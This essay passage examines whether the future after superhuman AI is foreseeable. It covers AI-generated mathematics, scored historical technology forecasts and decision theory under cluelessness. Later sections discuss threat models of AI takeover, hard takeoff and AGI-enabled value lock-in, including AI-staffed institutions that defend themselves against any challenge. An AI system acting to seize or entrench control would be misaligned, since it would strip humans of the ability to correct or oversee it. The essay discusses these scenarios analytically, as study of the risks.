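Mathematics is a more demanding case. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's commercial service.

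International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists two of the claimed results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The other is a solution to a problem about infinite-dimensional algebras that dates from the 1940s. Experts normally take months or years to accept results of this importance, and they have not confirmed these. The independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed them either.

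A computer can check some of the proofs. Mathematicians write these in Lean, a programming language, in enough detail for software to confirm that every step follows from the ones before. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean. People have to check the other 58 per cent by reading them. On 7 October, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in a proof, which reduced the total to 719, and revised fourteen others.

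Even after software verifies a proof, a person has to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because the software can correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem. According to Techno-Science, formalisation also can't establish whether a result is new or important.

The proof checker Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands. A person understands a proof when she can identify the main idea it depends on, say what would go wrong without that idea, and use it elsewhere. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. Mathematicians later confirmed the theorem with other software, but many still felt that they didn't know why it was true.

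The gap between checking and understanding could grow. A specialist who needed a month to study each family would take 31 years to study them all. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) notes that verifying the results may take far longer than generating them did, and that some mathematicians worry about judging hundreds of results from a closed model. OpenAI has published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for only ten families. It has also promised to pay for workshops on understanding the main results, which suggests that it considers the work of understanding them unfinished.

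Nothing so far suggests that any of the proofs is beyond human understanding. The manuscripts are in ordinary mathematical language, and somebody understood one proof well enough to find the wrong sign. But one would expect this from a model that learned from human writing, so it is weak evidence about minds that develop their own concepts. Stronger evidence of a limit to human understanding would be a proof that Lean accepted but that specialists still couldn't explain to one another after years of study with the model's help.

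### Understanding afterwards and foreseeing beforehand

Even if Sullivan and Deutsch were right that people can understand anything, Vinge could still be right that they can't foresee what follows a singularity. Once someone shows her a chess combination, a player can follow it even if she would never have found it herself. A mathematician who can read one of the new proofs today couldn't have written it last year. Popper's argument that we can't know future discoveries in advance applies even if we can easily understand them once they are made.

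Sullivan expected the future to surprise us, and noted that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898. But he claimed that we can imagine many possibilities beforehand, and that whatever does happen will probably be "explainable to us".

Yudkowsky thought that superhuman minds might work in ways people could not understand but still affect humanity in simple ways. He said he might even bet that their observable behaviour would follow a few rules anyone could understand, because the basic questions about humanity's fate, such as whether such minds value people at all, seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

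To understand something afterwards, people also need an explanation that arrives in time to be useful. Sullivan compared a person studying a faster mind to an old computer trying to break a code whose key changes every day. The computer can find each key eventually, but only after the key has expired. If engineers needed a year to understand a system that redesigned itself every month, they would understand how it worked a year ago but might not know what it would do next.

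## Whether foresight stops at a boundary or fades, judged by past forecasts

In Vinge's picture of an "opaque wall", people can foresee some way ahead, but nothing after superhuman minds arrive. His critics thought that foresight gets steadily worse with distance, as it always has, and that no single event marks its limit. Researchers have since scored several large sets of old forecasts, which provide some evidence of how well people foresee technology decades ahead.

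### A wall or a fog

In 1998 Hanson wrote that he saw no sharp horizon and that "our vision just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". He accepted that new kinds of mind might thicken the fog somewhat. In his view, the years after the first superhuman machine would be harder to foresee than the years before it, much as 2050 is harder to foresee than 2030.

Alexander Chislenko, another of the 1998 commentators, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on the observer. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since they had never understood the trends changing civilisation, and would find a future full of intelligent machines about as confusing as the present.

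Michael Lorrey took this idea further in *Re: Singularity*, an exchange on the Extropians' list. He argued that people approaching the singularity would see further ahead as they increased their own intelligence, and so would never reach the horizon. Another member, den Otter, replied that the arrival of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. Both could be right, because Lorrey was talking about foresight and den Otter about an event. But, as Vinge also held, people who didn't increase their intelligence wouldn't gain this foresight.

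The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, so breakdowns and power shortages would slow any runaway growth. For example, if a resistive term changes the growth rate in the 1960 population formula from aN² to aN² − bN³, growth stops at N = a/b.

Vinge later allowed for a gradual transition. In comments added to his essay in 2003, he distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or even more than a century. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he said that people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. If they couldn't agree on the date to within ten years, it would be hard to say where foresight stopped. In a hard takeoff, however, foresight could fade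 so quickly that people would hardly notice the difference between that and stopping at a boundary.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each one from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better. About 45 per cent met that standard, according to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

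The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers with many uses. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and similar jobs, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies whose capabilities keep rising while their costs fall. Lower costs let more people experiment, which helps the trend continue.

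Chislenko was warier of trends. He thought people paid most attention to whichever quantity was about to peak. They had plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Albright's advice to look for a reason why a trend should continue partly avoids this mistake, but it is still hard to know when that reason will stop applying.

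Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that gave the hundred innovations on their main list "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000. They may not have meant this as a probability, but Muehlhauser found support for that reading in a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. They described those as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities between about 17 and 83 per cent. Each innovation on the main list should therefore have had more than an 83 per cent chance.

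The Brier score shows how much this overconfidence matters. It is the average of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If 45 of 100 forecasts came true, someone who had given every one a 90 per cent chance would score

0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Someone who knew nothing about the innovations and gave each a 50 per cent chance would have scored 0.25, where lower is better. Kahn and Wiener did worse than that. But a sceptic who gave each innovation a 10 per cent chance would also have done worse, scoring 0.37.

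Their list may still have been useful to a reader in 1967, since most inventions that people can imagine never arrive and nearly half of those on the list did. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts about the same hundred innovations at the time, so we can't tell how surprising the successes were.

### Three science-fiction writers

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research on forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who thought a lot about the future but became famous for their fiction. The researchers searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and excluded their fiction. They marked each forecast correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested.

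The figures below cover forecasts made at least 30 years ahead and exclude ambiguous ones. Most had no date, so the researchers usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated forecasts. The column on economic and cultural effects is the total minus the forecasts about technology alone.

| Writer | All forecasts correct | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
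|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. Together they got 51 per cent of their predictions about capabilities right and 35 per cent of those about use. The university lecture notes *Is specific technological progress predictable?* suggest that this is because societies can choose to use the same technology differently, and because people often need time to decide what an invention is for.

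Asimov's successes include two detailed forecasts from 1964 about 2014, that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people do business from Bali as easily as from London, but in 1949 he expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Some of Heinlein's few successes were easy, such as the forecast that nobody would travel through time.

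Karnofsky concludes that the three writers did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a casual attempt. He had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history and critics had replied that long-range forecasts are worthless. He chose the writers for their fame, without first checking their accuracy. But fame might favour good forecasters, because novels set in futures that soon look silly may be less likely to become classics. Asimov was also a well-known writer on science, so he was not a typical thoughtful person.

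### Why Kurzweil's marks differ so much

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky placed in the Accelerating Change school, made predictions in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of change because he realised that many technology businesses fail through bad timing.

Kurzweil's reported accuracy depends on who is counting. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as only a year or two late. A software engineer who checked the list Diamandis cited put the figure at 7 per cent. Diamandis wasn't neutral, since he had co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

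Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019. For 2009, they judged about as many predictions at least weakly true as at least weakly false. For 2019, 34 people took part, and 24 of them graded all 105 predictions. The result was 12 per cent true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecided, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

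About half of Kurzweil's predictions for ten years ahead were at least weakly true, compared with about a quarter of those for twenty years ahead, leaving out undecided answers. This drop is what one would expect if foresight fades. But he is only one forecaster, and his predictions for 2019 may have been bolder. For example, he expected a fully convincing artificial sense of touch to be widely available, and phone calls so realistic that a person could think the other caller was in the room.

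Graders disagree partly because some predictions contain several claims. If a paragraph makes three independent claims and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. A grader who counts each claim separately will therefore give about twice as high a mark as one who requires the whole paragraph to be correct. One reader who required whole paragraphs to be correct gave Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 a score of 10 to 20 per cent.

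Vague wording also lets the grader's sympathies affect the score. The prediction that "students learn from computers" could mean all students, most of them or a few. A commenter in *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that charitable readers will accept a vague prediction that others reject. The commenter also notes that misunderstandings tend to lower the score, because a prediction randomly altered by misreading will probably be false.

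Graders and readers can disagree about whether a forecast came true. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb Research marked this wrong because the surrounding passage describes travel for ordinary people, including an elderly aunt who has moved to the Moon. A reader objected that the first satellite went up only eight years later. Arb Research had also marked as correct Heinlein's forecast that one electronic brain would control all aircraft, but changed the grade to ambiguous after another complaint.

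Forecasters can also raise their scores by choosing what to predict. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets, mostly because he bet against other people's extravagant claims. Winning such bets takes good judgement, but it gives little idea of what the future will be like.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed a scheme for classifying predictions about AI and tested its methods on five famous cases, including Kurzweil's predictions and Omohundro's claim that advanced AI systems would have certain drives. Omohundro's claim, like some others about AI, has no deadline, so people have to judge it by its reasoning and by how such systems behave.

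### What a hit rate leaves out

All these scores measure how often predictions came true, not how much of what happened had been predicted.

Clarke divided inventions into those people had long expected and those that surprised everyone. According to the blog essay *Welcome to the Future*, his expected inventions included cars, submarines and robots, as well as some that have never been invented, such as levitation and telepathy, while his surprises included X-rays. The essay suggests that Galileo could have understood a steam turbine but would have been baffled by radar or a nuclear reactor.

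Suppose a forecaster in 1890 made ten predictions and eight came true. Her hit rate would be 80 per cent, but if she had never thought of X-rays or nuclear weapons, she would have missed much of what mattered in the next sixty years. Nobody can easily calculate what share of important events people foresaw, because there is no agreed list of them.

Kahn and Wiener got 45 per cent of their list right, but they could still have missed most of what would matter. That possibility supports the claim that the period after a singularity is unknowable. The inventions people had long expected mostly let them do something they already wanted to do, such as fly or talk to someone far away. The surprises usually depended on scientific facts that nobody yet knew, which fits Popper's argument that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries.

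### Vinge's forecasts in October 2026

Vinge made his forecast easier to check than most by giving dates. The writer Charles Platt had told him that AI enthusiasts had been promising superhuman intelligence for thirty years, so Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030 for its arrival to avoid what he called a "relative-time ambiguity". Ten years later he still thought this range reasonable.

He was right that it wouldn't come before 2005, and his range has about four years left. Machines surpass people at chess and at a growing number of other tasks, but none yet surpasses the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026) forecasts an important step towards this, that an autonomous team of AIs will do better research on AI models than a human-led team with the same time and computing power.

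Vinge gave no probability, but suppose a follower of his in 1993 had given the range a 90 per cent chance, spread evenly over its 26 years. With no superhuman mind by October 2026, only about 15 of those 90 percentage points are left. The other 10 points, for a later date or never, are untouched. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is now

14.6/(14.6 + 10) ≈ 59 per cent

This calculation uses only how much time has passed. Recent progress in AI is a reason to put the chance higher, and evidence of obstacles would be one to put it lower.

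The abstract of the 1993 paper contains a bolder forecast, that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That period ended in early 2023. The forecast looks wrong, but "technological means" is vague enough that a defender could say the necessary computers existed and only the right program was missing.

His claims about hardware have been more accurate. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the raw power of the human brain in ten to forty years. In 2022, the fastest supercomputer reached 10^18 operations a second, the upper estimate that Restrepo cites for the brain.

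He also wrote that one sign the singularity was not coming would be that improvements in computer hardware began to level off in the early 2000s, because people were unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Thompson and colleagues found that growth in microprocessor performance did fall sharply after 2003. But researchers built large AI systems by running many specialised chips in parallel. Even someone who had correctly predicted the slowdown could have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

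By 2003, Vinge thought software was a more serious obstacle than hardware. He suggested, only half seriously, that the usefulness of software might grow with the logarithm of hardware power. If so, software that doubled in usefulness when hardware went from a thousand units of power to a million would need a trillion units to double again.

Vinge seems to have been wrong about the easiest route to superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he thought it very likely that improving human intelligence with computers would be much easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch. He also thought the internet, as a combined tool of people and machines, might bring about the singularity first. So far, AI programs have advanced much faster than attempts to connect computers directly to the brain. The internet mattered a great deal, but largely because it supplied the text that language models learned from.

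Vinge also expected automation to take over "higher and higher level jobs", and it has moved in that direction. His examples in 1993 were programs that did symbolic mathematics and helped engineers with design. Programs now write software and attempt proofs of famous conjectures. But he expected "true technological unemployment" as the singularity approached, and no country yet has mass unemployment that economists generally blame on AI. Like the science-fiction writers, he was better at predicting what machines could do than how they would affect society.

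He predicted that the breakthrough would probably surprise people, perhaps including the researchers responsible, whom he imagined explaining that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". This prediction can't be judged until the breakthrough happens. Several companies now say they are trying to build superintelligence, so its arrival would not be entirely unexpected. The researchers might still be surprised by which system was first, or by how soon it came.

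### Forecasting AI one year ahead

The State of AI Report tests present-day foresight by publishing a set of forecasts every year and grading them the next. Of the 69 graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if each partly right forecast counts as half a hit.

The authors label 18 of these forecasts as research. With half marks for partial results, these score 64 per cent, while the other 51, on subjects such as policy, industry and hardware, score 55 per cent. This is the same pattern as in the science-fiction writers' results, but the samples are small and the difference could easily be due to chance.

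The forecasters grade their own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the best existing accuracy, 90.88 per cent, with a tenth of the parameters. They counted this as correct although the model they cited reached 89.53 per cent with about a fifth of the parameters. However, forecasts that come true after their one-year deadline count as misses. In 2021 they also predicted that Anthropic would become a third major centre of research on artificial general intelligence. This had not happened by the deadline the next year, but the company now makes some of the most capable models.

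If foresight were already reaching a boundary, one might expect these forecasts to get worse as AI improved. With half marks for partial results, the forecasts made from 2018 to 2021 scored 58 per cent and those made since scored 56 per cent. The latest set scored 45 per cent, about the same as the first set's 44. This is weak evidence against a boundary, because the authors choose new questions every year and may choose easier ones when the field becomes less predictable.

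People got about 48 per cent of forecasts right when looking one year ahead at AI and about 45 per cent right when looking 33 years ahead at technology in general, but foresight fades more than this small gap suggests. Forecasters tend to choose claims that are neither obvious nor hopeless, and they make them more detailed when the date is close. Kahn and Wiener's long-range forecasts included the claim that businesses would use computers widely, while the State of AI Report's short-range forecasts include the claim that Visa or Mastercard will make a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Hit rates can therefore stay near a half even as forecasters foresee less at longer range.

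Better forecasters might also push the horizon further away. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, on a set of questions called ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while the models had kept improving. The company also found that one model's predictions correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, so the model may have done little more than repeat them. If AI models become better forecasters than people, anyone who can use them will be able to predict further ahead. Lorrey's retreating horizon would then apply even to people whose own intelligence hadn't changed, as long as they had good reason to trust the models.

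### How to tell a wall from a fog

A good test would have forecasters answer the same questions at many distances in time, giving a probability each time. They might estimate the chance of an event twenty years before the deadline, then ten, then five. If foresight fades, their scores should get gradually worse with distance until they are no better than uninformed guesses. If foresight stops at a boundary, forecasts made before some event should do well for dates before it and fail for all dates after it, even slightly later ones. Kurzweil's two sets of predictions come closest to this design, but they cover only two distances and different questions.

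No past forecaster has faced the event Vinge had in mind, the arrival of minds more capable than human ones. Asimov could guess that people would want to read on a phone because he knew what people like to do. The inventions Kahn and Wiener forecast also depended on human engineers and customers. Someone who thinks foresight stops at a boundary can accept every successful forecast in these studies and reply that they were all about a world without such minds.

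The nearest exceptions are narrow. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that the company DeepMind would make a breakthrough in the video game StarCraft, and its program AlphaStar soon beat one of the world's strongest players 5–0. The forecasters could predict the program's success without being able to play at its level, but people had chosen its goal and written the rules of the game.

People have usually predicted machines' abilities better than their effects on society, and have done worst at predicting discoveries that nobody had imagined. If that pattern continues, a gradual loss of foresight would affect forecasts about social life long before forecasts about computing power. Past forecasts can't show, however, whether foresight will stop abruptly when the first superhuman minds appear.

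A soft takeoff would give people time to test whether foresight stops at a boundary or fades. Forecasters could publish probabilities for the next one, five and ten years, repeat this every year, and see whether the longer forecasts failed first or all of them failed together. A hard takeoff lasting a few hundred hours would not leave enough time to collect the results.

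## Whether decisions today can rest on expectations about such a future

In the 1998 debate, Bostrom argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, as the strong form of the unknowability claim holds, then nobody can tell whether an act today would make that world better or worse. People would then have no reason to steer towards one kind of singularity rather than another.

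Hanson took up Sandberg's comparison with believers who end an explanation by citing the will of God. He said that the word "unknowable" had stopped many capable people from thinking past a certain point. He added that some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to do so, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans instead.

Vinge replied that speculating about superhuman minds was fun and, under a soft takeoff, "a matter of life and death". He thought scenarios could suggest warning signs and safer strategies. In one of his scenarios, two countries each believe that the first to build a superhuman mind will win for good, and they take increasing risks as the race reaches its last hours. He feared that a hard takeoff during such an arms race might cause human extinction.

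A belief isn't false just because it discourages people. The proof that nobody can square the circle rightly ended a long inquiry. But the weak form of the claim that we can't predict this future still allows some knowledge, and a decision may need very little. Someone choosing between two policies only has to know which is better on average.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

Philosophers call people clueless when they have no justified view on whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. This cluelessness doesn't depend on a singularity. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), divides its possible sources into simple and complex ones.

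In a simple case, a man holds a door for a stranger. The delay changes whom she meets that day, and perhaps whom she marries, so one of her descendants may be a tyrant who would otherwise never have been born. But letting the door close could just as easily produce a tyrant. He has no evidence either way, so he can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out and hold the door because it is polite. Greaves thinks this reasoning is sound.

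In a complex case, people have evidence on both sides and no good way to weigh it. A charity that saves children's lives may also change the size of the next generation, the local economy and what voters expect of their government. Each effect has a plausible cause, and nothing suggests that the effects cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

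Most decisions about a singularity are of the complex kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of merging all work on advanced AI into a single project. This would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it might give one group far too much power.

### When the odds are a range

Suppose an official has to decide whether to back such a project. If nobody abuses it, the world gains 10 units of value. If somebody uses it to seize power, the world loses 40. With p as the probability of abuse, the expected value of backing it is

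10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This is positive if p is below 20 per cent. After reading the arguments, she finds any figure from 10 to 40 per cent reasonable. At 10 per cent the project is worth +5, and at 40 per cent it is worth −10.

She could settle on one number, but it would be hard to defend 25 per cent over 18, and 18 would reverse her decision. Some philosophers therefore think she should keep the whole range as her state of belief, which they call an imprecise probability. One argument for this adds a small bonus of 0.1 units to backing the project. The bonus would settle the matter if she had judged the two options exactly equal, but in practice she would be as unsure as before. The range accounts for this because the project would still be worth anywhere from −9.9 to +5.1 units.

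Critics rightly object that the ends of the range are as arbitrary as a single number, but their exact values matter less. If her range were 12 to 45 per cent, the project would still look good at one end and bad at the other.

A range of probabilities gives a range of expected values, so she needs a further rule to choose. The table scores refusal as 0.

| Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range, 25 per cent | Refuse, because the project is worth −2.5 |
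| Compare the worst expected values | Refuse, because −10 is worse than 0 |
| Compare the best expected values | Back it, because +5 is better than 0 |
| Keep the largest possible regret small | Refuse, because backing could turn out 10 units worse than refusing, and refusing only 5 units worse than backing |
| Allow any option that no other option beats across the whole range | Either |

The last rule fits the idea of cluelessness best, but it doesn't help her decide. The cautious rules do give an answer, partly because the example assumes that refusing is certain to have a value of zero. In reality, several competing AI projects could also end in disaster, and her range for that might be just as wide, in which case caution would no longer clearly favour refusing.

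### How long an influence lasts

Even an act that is clearly good now may make no difference later. The philosopher Christian Tarsney discusses this worry in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022). Longtermism is the view that we should choose actions mainly for their effects on the very distant future. The challenge is that our predictable influence on the future may shrink over time faster than the stakes grow.

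Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance r that some unrelated event wipes out an act's effect. The share of the effect that we can expect to remain after t years is

(1 − r)^t

If r is 0.1 per cent, about 37 per cent remains after 1,000 years. If r is 1 per cent, only about 0.004 per cent remains.

If an act does one unit of good a year until its effect ends, and the chance of the effect ending is r each year, the act will do about 1/r units of good on average. That is 1,000 units if r is 0.1% and 100 if r is 1%, even if civilisation lasts for billions of years. The rate matters far more if civilisation expands through space in all directions at a steady speed, because the amount at stake each year grows with the cube of time. The expected total is then proportional to 1/r⁴, so cutting r to a tenth makes the total ten thousand times as large.

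Nobody can measure r for the next thousand years, and uncertainty about it can greatly raise a plan's expected benefit. Suppose a planner is 99 per cent sure that r is 1 per cent, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the effect would never fade. The expected share of the effect that remains after 1,000 years is then about 1 per cent, more than 200 times what it would be without that chance. Nearly all of the expected benefit comes from a possibility she thinks very unlikely. Her plan makes sense only if she is willing to act on that possibility, so she would want to know whether any effect could last that long.

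Although extinction is permanent, the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people must still judge what would come afterwards. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of space at around 50 per cent. If these chances are independent and both about a half, the chance that the region stays empty is about a quarter, so preventing extinction would mostly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does.

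The same applies to a takeover by AI, since the machines would probably build a civilisation of their own. Someone who thinks we can't compare distant civilisations has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover, though they would still have a strong short-term reason, because it might kill everyone.

### How AI might make values last

Lock-in, a state in which values or institutions persist for a very long time once set, would bring r close to zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence would make this possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. Their argument has three premises:

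1. With AGI, people could store a detailed account of their values without losing any of it.
2. They could build institutions, staffed by AI, that would faithfully pursue those values.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, nothing on Earth would be able to stop it.

If these are true, such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

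The storage premise has mathematical support. If each of three copies of a bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only about 0.03 per cent of the time, and with five copies, about 0.001 per cent. If the copies are kept in different places, some would also survive a local disaster. An AI system can store far more than a written constitution, because people could ask it how its founders would have judged a new case.

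Finnveden and colleagues accept that the premise about faithful institutions is less secure. Nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI exactly the values its designers intend, and a system's values may change as it learns. They suggest restarting an unaltered copy of the original system for important decisions, or having many copies vote. An institution could also forbid any line of thought that threatened its values, even if that meant ending progress in philosophy.

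The premise about power holds only if the institution can defeat rebels, rivals and natural disasters. If it already controlled most of the economy, it would have the resources to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building dangerous weapons. More powerful aliens might still overthrow it.

Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then secures the next forty. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover more than a million years. The government would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all if the risk of failure stayed at 5 per cent per period, but about a 90 per cent chance if the risk started at 5 per cent and halved each period. Permanent rule therefore depends on the risk continuing to fall, which is why MacAskill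 compares it to escape velocity.

He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks human extinction and AI takeover will account for less than half of that reduction.

### Would a lasting future be a predictable one?

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what observers can predict. Before lock-in, it is notably uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. An observer who knew which values had been locked in could then forecast very far ahead, much as Bostrom's track hypothesis suggests.

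This helps people living before a singularity much less. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. A gambler can be sure that the ball will settle but have no idea where. Similarly, people today might predict that some set of values will last but not which one.

Lock-in would make the later world easier to influence, since a small action now could have permanent effects, but those effects could be bad. If someone can't tell whether an act is good or bad, permanence makes her choice matter more without helping her tell which it is. The argument for acting on long-run expectations therefore also has to assume that we can recognise at least some better and worse outcomes in advance. This assumption is easier to accept for extremes, such as rule by a dictator who tortures his enemies for fun, than for a choice between two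 decent constitutions.

History gives some reason to doubt that anything will last. Finnveden and colleagues note that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. But they argue that a world government with AI soldiers might escape what ended past regimes, namely foreign armies, the deaths of leaders, new technology and rebellion. The evidence on death is mixed, since they also cite Sandberg's finding that dictators who didn't age would rule only four more years on average.

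A commenter on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go*, a post summarising MacAskill's argument, thinks that the power to redesign minds would make the world less stable. The commenter expects it to act like faster evolution, with groups that fixed their values permanently losing to groups that could still change. This is a good objection as long as there are rivals. It is much weaker if one power already controls nearly everything, or if, as MacAskill thinks possible, star systems are so easy to defend that nobody can take one from its first owners.

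Popper's argument also raises a difficulty for locking in values. A society that is still making discoveries can't foresee what it will learn, so it can't be sure that it will still hold the same values afterwards. Lock-in would be safest if the society had already discovered everything important or had stopped looking.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in will be feasible. Perhaps hardly anyone would choose to create an institution that they could never change. Or perhaps people who reflected for long enough would all reach similar values, in which case it would matter less who created the institution. But a group could feel forced to act first if it feared that its rivals might lock in their own values.

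### What to settle now and what to leave

One argument for leaving hard decisions to later people is that they will know more. Some researchers hold a version of this view, in which the only urgent task is to make superintelligence safe, because it can then solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree about some problems. They see little long-term value, for example, in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology, and technology for changing human preferences, until later.

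One argument for preparing now is that some problems could arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a politician or company might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control any superintelligence that came later.

Decisions today can also rest on the expectation that an opportunity will soon close. New treaties can take years to negotiate, even with very clever advisers, and early rules tend to last. The last significant international agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new ones by around 2027. A rule about asteroid mining might therefore influence who later owns other star systems.

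The remaining case is an agreement that people will sign only while they don't know who will win. Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one can choose between a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's later resources and a 20 per cent chance of all of them. If the value it gets from resources rises with their square root, the guaranteed share is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20, so it should take the guarantee. Once it has won, it no longer has this reason to share. The argument fails for a government that values each additional unit of resources as much as the first.

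Speed makes advance preparation more important. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Vinge said speculation was vital under a soft takeoff, when people would have time to use it. But in a hard takeoff, they would have to rely entirely on what they had worked out beforehand.

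Leaving a decision until later can also require action now. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlers' probes beyond the Solar System. Without one, whoever launched first might decide the matter for everyone. Their policy assumes that later decision-makers will be wiser and reasonably well-meaning, which is an expectation about the future. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill writes that the case "stands or falls" with its concrete proposals, and acknowledges that nobody has yet examined them deeply.

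### Acting without a forecast

A planner who can't say what will happen can still list what might. Mitchell Porter, another of the 1998 commentators, proposed collecting every scenario for the singularity, including those in which it never comes, and asking which assumptions set them apart. Each assumption becomes a question, and each combination of answers becomes a cell in a table. An empty cell is a kind of future that nobody has thought through. A small version, with two questions, might look like this:

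| | Several powers remain | One group gains control |
|---|---|---|
| The change takes decades | Rivals can negotiate as they go | Citizens and courts have time to resist |
| The change takes weeks | Only treaties already in force will help | Only limits already built into the AI will help |

The table contains no probabilities, but it suggests that people should start early on treaties and technical limits, in case the change is fast.

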